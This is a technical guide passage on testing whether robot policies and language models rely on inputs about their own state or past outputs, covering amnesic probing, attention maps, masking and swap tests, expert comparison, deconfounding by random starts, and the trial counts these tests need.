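Some researchers look inside the network for signs of reliance. They may use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal state, or an attention map, which shows how much weight the network gives to each part of its input when it combines them. Both can show that information is present, but that information may have no effect on the policy's actions.

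*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe of BERT's internal state could tell with 83% accuracy whether a word ended a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. To remove this information, the researchers trained a classifier to find it, deleted the directions in the internal state that the classifier used, and repeated this until no such classifier did better than always giving the more common answer. BERT's accuracy at predicting words hardly changed, from 94.0% to 94.3%.

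Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe had also found information about phrase boundaries, but only the parts of speech mattered at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues note that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries.

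*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for showing that a network relies on a piece of information. The information must be present, removing it must hurt performance, the harm must exceed that of a random removal, and restoring the information must undo most of the harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares removal with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one input into the network's processing of another. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient.

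Attention maps have a similar weakness. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention patterns can lead to the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights are only a noisy guide to an input's importance. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends a more limited role for attention by isolating the part of it that affects the output.

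The kitchen study shows that an attention map can completely miss a self input. One version of the model received its last eight body readings in the part that generates movements. Removing them did not change the attention in the vision and language part, because the readings enter the model only after that part. Yet the version with the readings had the highest success rate on the multi-stage tasks.

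### Step 5: Mask the self input, with a control

Masking replaces an input about the policy's own body or past output with a value that carries no information. If the behaviour changes, either the policy was using the input or the replacement value disrupted its behaviour. Li and colleagues did not establish which explanation was right when they set a robot's body readings to zero, and neither did Jung and Park when they covered a humanoid's wrist cameras.

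It is better to replace the self input with a familiar value, such as a reading from another moment, as in the kitchen study's repeated-frame control. Another option is to train a second policy without the self input, as Zhao and colleagues did for new table heights. This avoids giving a policy unfamiliar replacement values, but it shows what a new policy can learn, which may differ from how the old one worked.

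Cui and colleagues also checked their test by moving the wrist camera for NORA, which doesn't receive that camera's images. This should have changed nothing, but 30 of 2,000 trials ended differently, so the researchers decided not to interpret differences in success rate as small as those seen in this check. They also checked that their disturbance was big enough to matter. Random errors of 2 cm in the position reported to OpenVLA-OFT left its success rate at 96%, while the same errors in the position used by the robot's motor controller cut it to 47%.

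The first action of a trial is especially informative because the images are still identical and only the reading has been altered. For π0.5, the largest errors in the reading changed the first action no more than drawing a new random sample did. X-VLA's first action changed clearly, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7%.

To test the language model, the experimenter can replace every past decision with "Recorded". If accuracy improves, the past decisions were probably lowering it. Accuracy on the two-meal limit may still fall, because the input no longer shows what the model has approved.

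### Step 6: Swap the self input, then swap the scene

A swap replaces one real value with another. For example, with the mug on the left, the mug robot could receive the starting joint readings from a demonstration in which the mug was on the right, while its arm stays where it is. If the policy relies on these readings to choose a side, it will reach to the right.

Swapping the reading gives stronger evidence than zeroing it because the swap should cause a particular mistake. Almost any damage can make a robot perform worse, but general damage would not specifically make it reach for the empty side. The swapped reading also stays within the range of the training data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar standard from research on language models, in which researchers change one factor, disturb the rest as little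 as possible, and check whether the result moves in the direction they predicted.

The combination of inputs is still unfamiliar, because the camera shows the arm turned left while the readings indicate that it is turned right. A control can use readings from a demonstration in which the mug was on the *same* side but the arm's posture differed just as much. The mismatch is then equally large, but it should not cause the policy to change sides.

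The reverse test keeps the readings and moves the mug. Invented results for all four combinations, with 20 trials each, might look like this:

| Position of the mug | Reached right, with readings from a left-side demonstration | Reached right, with readings from a right-side demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Changing the readings raises the share of reaches to the right by 70 percentage points when the mug is on the left and by 65 when it is on the right. Moving the mug raises that share by 25 or 20 points, depending on the readings. This policy uses both the readings and the mug's position, but the readings affect its choice about three times as much.

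Moving the arm instead, as in the joint swap on the humanoid, can't show whether the policy responds to the readings or to the camera images.

The test for the language model keeps the current claim fixed, say a $38 meal, and changes the history. One history contains ten valid claims that the model approved, and the other contains ten invalid claims that it rejected. Both histories need to be correct because, in the experiments with edited histories, errors alone could make a model less accurate. Changing ten correct approvals to rejections would introduce such errors. If the model rejects the $38 meal only after the history of rejections, that would suggest copying. The model might also be responding to signs that these employees tend to break the rules, but that shouldn't affect a claim that plainly meets them. The reverse test keeps the history fixed and raises the price to $60, which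 should turn an approval into a rejection.

### Step 7: Compare the response with an expert's

A policy can be sensitive to a self input for good reasons. For example, X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions, and Cui and colleagues argue that it needs the hand's current position as an input to compute them.

The experimenter has to decide in advance what the right response would be. If a robot reaching for a mug starts in a different posture, its joint movements should change but still bring its hand to the mug. A language model that reviews meal claims should reject an employee's third meal of the day if it has already approved two. Its test should include such claims alongside ordinary ones, because a model that ignored its history would get the ordinary claims right but wrongly approve the third meal.

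The kitchen study measured whether body readings move a policy's action towards the expert's. The researchers computed the action with the true readings, â, and with the readings switched off, â₀. With the expert's action written as a*, the two quantities to compare are

c = â − â₀ and r = a* − â₀.

Here c is the change that the readings produce, and r is the change that would have produced the expert's action. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the policy moves the hand 2 cm right without the readings, and 3 cm right and 1 cm down with them. The expert moves it 2 cm right and 3 cm down. Then c is 1 cm right and 1 cm down, and r is 3 cm down, so the cosine is 0.71 and c is 47% as long as r.

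When the part of the model that generates movements received the readings, the average cosine was 0.079 with only the current reading and 0.270 with the last eight. The history therefore moved the actions more in the expert's direction.

However, these comparisons used ordinary recordings, in which a shortcut also moves the action towards the expert's, which is why a policy learns it. The same measure can expose the shortcut only in scenes where the self input and the task disagree, with a* set to the right action for the mug's actual position.

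The most convincing result shows both that a policy fails and that correcting only the suspected input fixes it. Zhao and colleagues' pen robot failed at new table heights, then succeeded when they corrected only its reported gripper height.

### Finding inputs that are safe to hide

Once a test has found a shortcut, the next step is to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. De Haan and colleagues' mask search requires rewards or answers from an expert. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only control over how each demonstration starts.

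In the middle of a drive, nearly everything is correlated, including the dashboard lamp that lights when the driver brakes, because it all shares the same past. If the experimenters place pedestrians at random at the very start, before there is any past, the image of the road and the driver's braking both change with the pedestrians' positions. The lamp is off wherever the pedestrians are, because nobody has braked yet.

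The method records many such starts and checks every input against every variable in the underlying state, such as a pedestrian's position. It keeps an input if some state variable is statistically related both to that input at the start and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards. Otherwise, it hides the input. It measures these relationships with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect many kinds of dependence, including nonlinear ones.

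Choosing the starts at random prevents an unrecorded factor from affecting both the starting state and the misleading input. For example, if morning drives had more pedestrians and a brighter dashboard, brightness would look relevant.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never hides an input that the expert really uses. It may still keep some misleading ones. The proof depends on four assumptions:

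- The same causal relationships hold at every time step.
- The expert uses only inputs that come from the underlying state, so the lamp doesn't influence the driver.
- The expert reacts to an input within a fixed number of steps.
- The variables have smooth probability distributions, with no single value that has a positive probability of its own.

The starting states must also cover the whole range of possibilities, and the inputs must separate cleanly.

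Pfrommer and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and a coloured square in the image showed the expert's last action. The program compressed each image to three numbers and hid the one that represented the square. The resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, the method also clearly beat plain cloning but did less well than covering the misleading dot by hand. The researchers attribute this gap to imperfect separation of the inputs.

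The method suits past actions much better than body readings. A gripper's height is part of the underlying state, and an expert needs it to decide how far to move, so the method would keep it even if the policy also used it to infer the height of the table. Random starts can still help by making the gripper's position a less reliable guide to the task.

The tests suit different kinds of self input:

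| Test | Body readings | Past actions | Past text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline on self inputs alone | Good | Good | Good for short answers in a fixed format |
| Open loop against closed loop | Weak, because many faults cause a gap | Useful | Useful, with the model's own history against a correct one |
| Action predictability | Weak | Good | Useful for repeated answers |
| Masking | Needs a familiar replacement | Needs a familiar replacement | Easy, but may remove facts the model needs |
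| Swapping | Good, if the cameras don't reveal the true posture | Good, if the video doesn't reveal the true motion | Good, if both histories are correct |
| Comparison with an expert | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Random starting states | Keeps any reading that the expert needs | Good | No direct equivalent |

### How many trials a test needs

Robot trials are slow, so many of these tests use very few. In the humanoid's joint swap, the robot used the wrong hand in 7 of 8 trials in its default pose and in 0 of 4 after the researchers exchanged two joints. An exact test measures how easily chance could produce this split. There were 12 trials and 7 errors. If the exchange made no difference, the errors could fall on any 7 of the 12 trials with equal probability, which gives 792 possibilities. In only 8 of these do all seven errors fall among the first eight trials, so the p-value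 is

8 / 792 ≈ 0.01.

The reverse exchange raised wrong-hand attempts from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Only one of the 50,388 ways to distribute seven errors among the 19 attempts puts them all in the second group.

These calculations assume independent trials and a comparison chosen in advance. Someone who tries ten useless swaps has about a 10% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower. A small p-value can also leave the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% interval for the wrong-hand rate is 53–98% for 7 of 8 trials and 0–49% for 0 of 4, so the true difference could be modest or almost total.

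Those ranges are Wilson intervals, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot success rates. For a success rate p in n trials, the two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 20 trials per condition, this gives:

| Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–16% |
| 2 | 10% | 3–30% |
| 10 | 50% | 30–70% |
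| 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

Twenty trials are enough to distinguish 2 successes from 18 but far too few to distinguish 12 from 14. In a similar example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% probability that the second policy was better.

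The number of trials needed in each condition is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives about 353 trials, close to the 356 in *Physical AI* (2026). Distinguishing 50% from 90% takes only about 20. A shortcut that makes a robot fail completely is therefore cheap to detect, while a slight reliance on a self input can take hundreds of trials.

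*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites one team's standard of 50 trials per condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, with the policies run in random order and the evaluators unaware of which policy is running. It also reports a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with a continuous score. The direction of the mug robot's first movement could serve as such a score.

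The experimenter can also pair trials by testing each of 20 mug positions once with each set of joint readings. If the robot changes sides in nine positions, always in the predicted direction, the probability of all nine changes going the same way by chance is 2 × (½)⁹, or about 0.004.

Showing that a self input is harmless takes more than failing to find an effect. Cui and colleagues called a disturbance harmless only if the whole 95% interval for the success rate stayed above 95% of the normal rate. By that standard, even 20 successes in 20 trials wouldn't be enough for a robot that normally succeeds every time.
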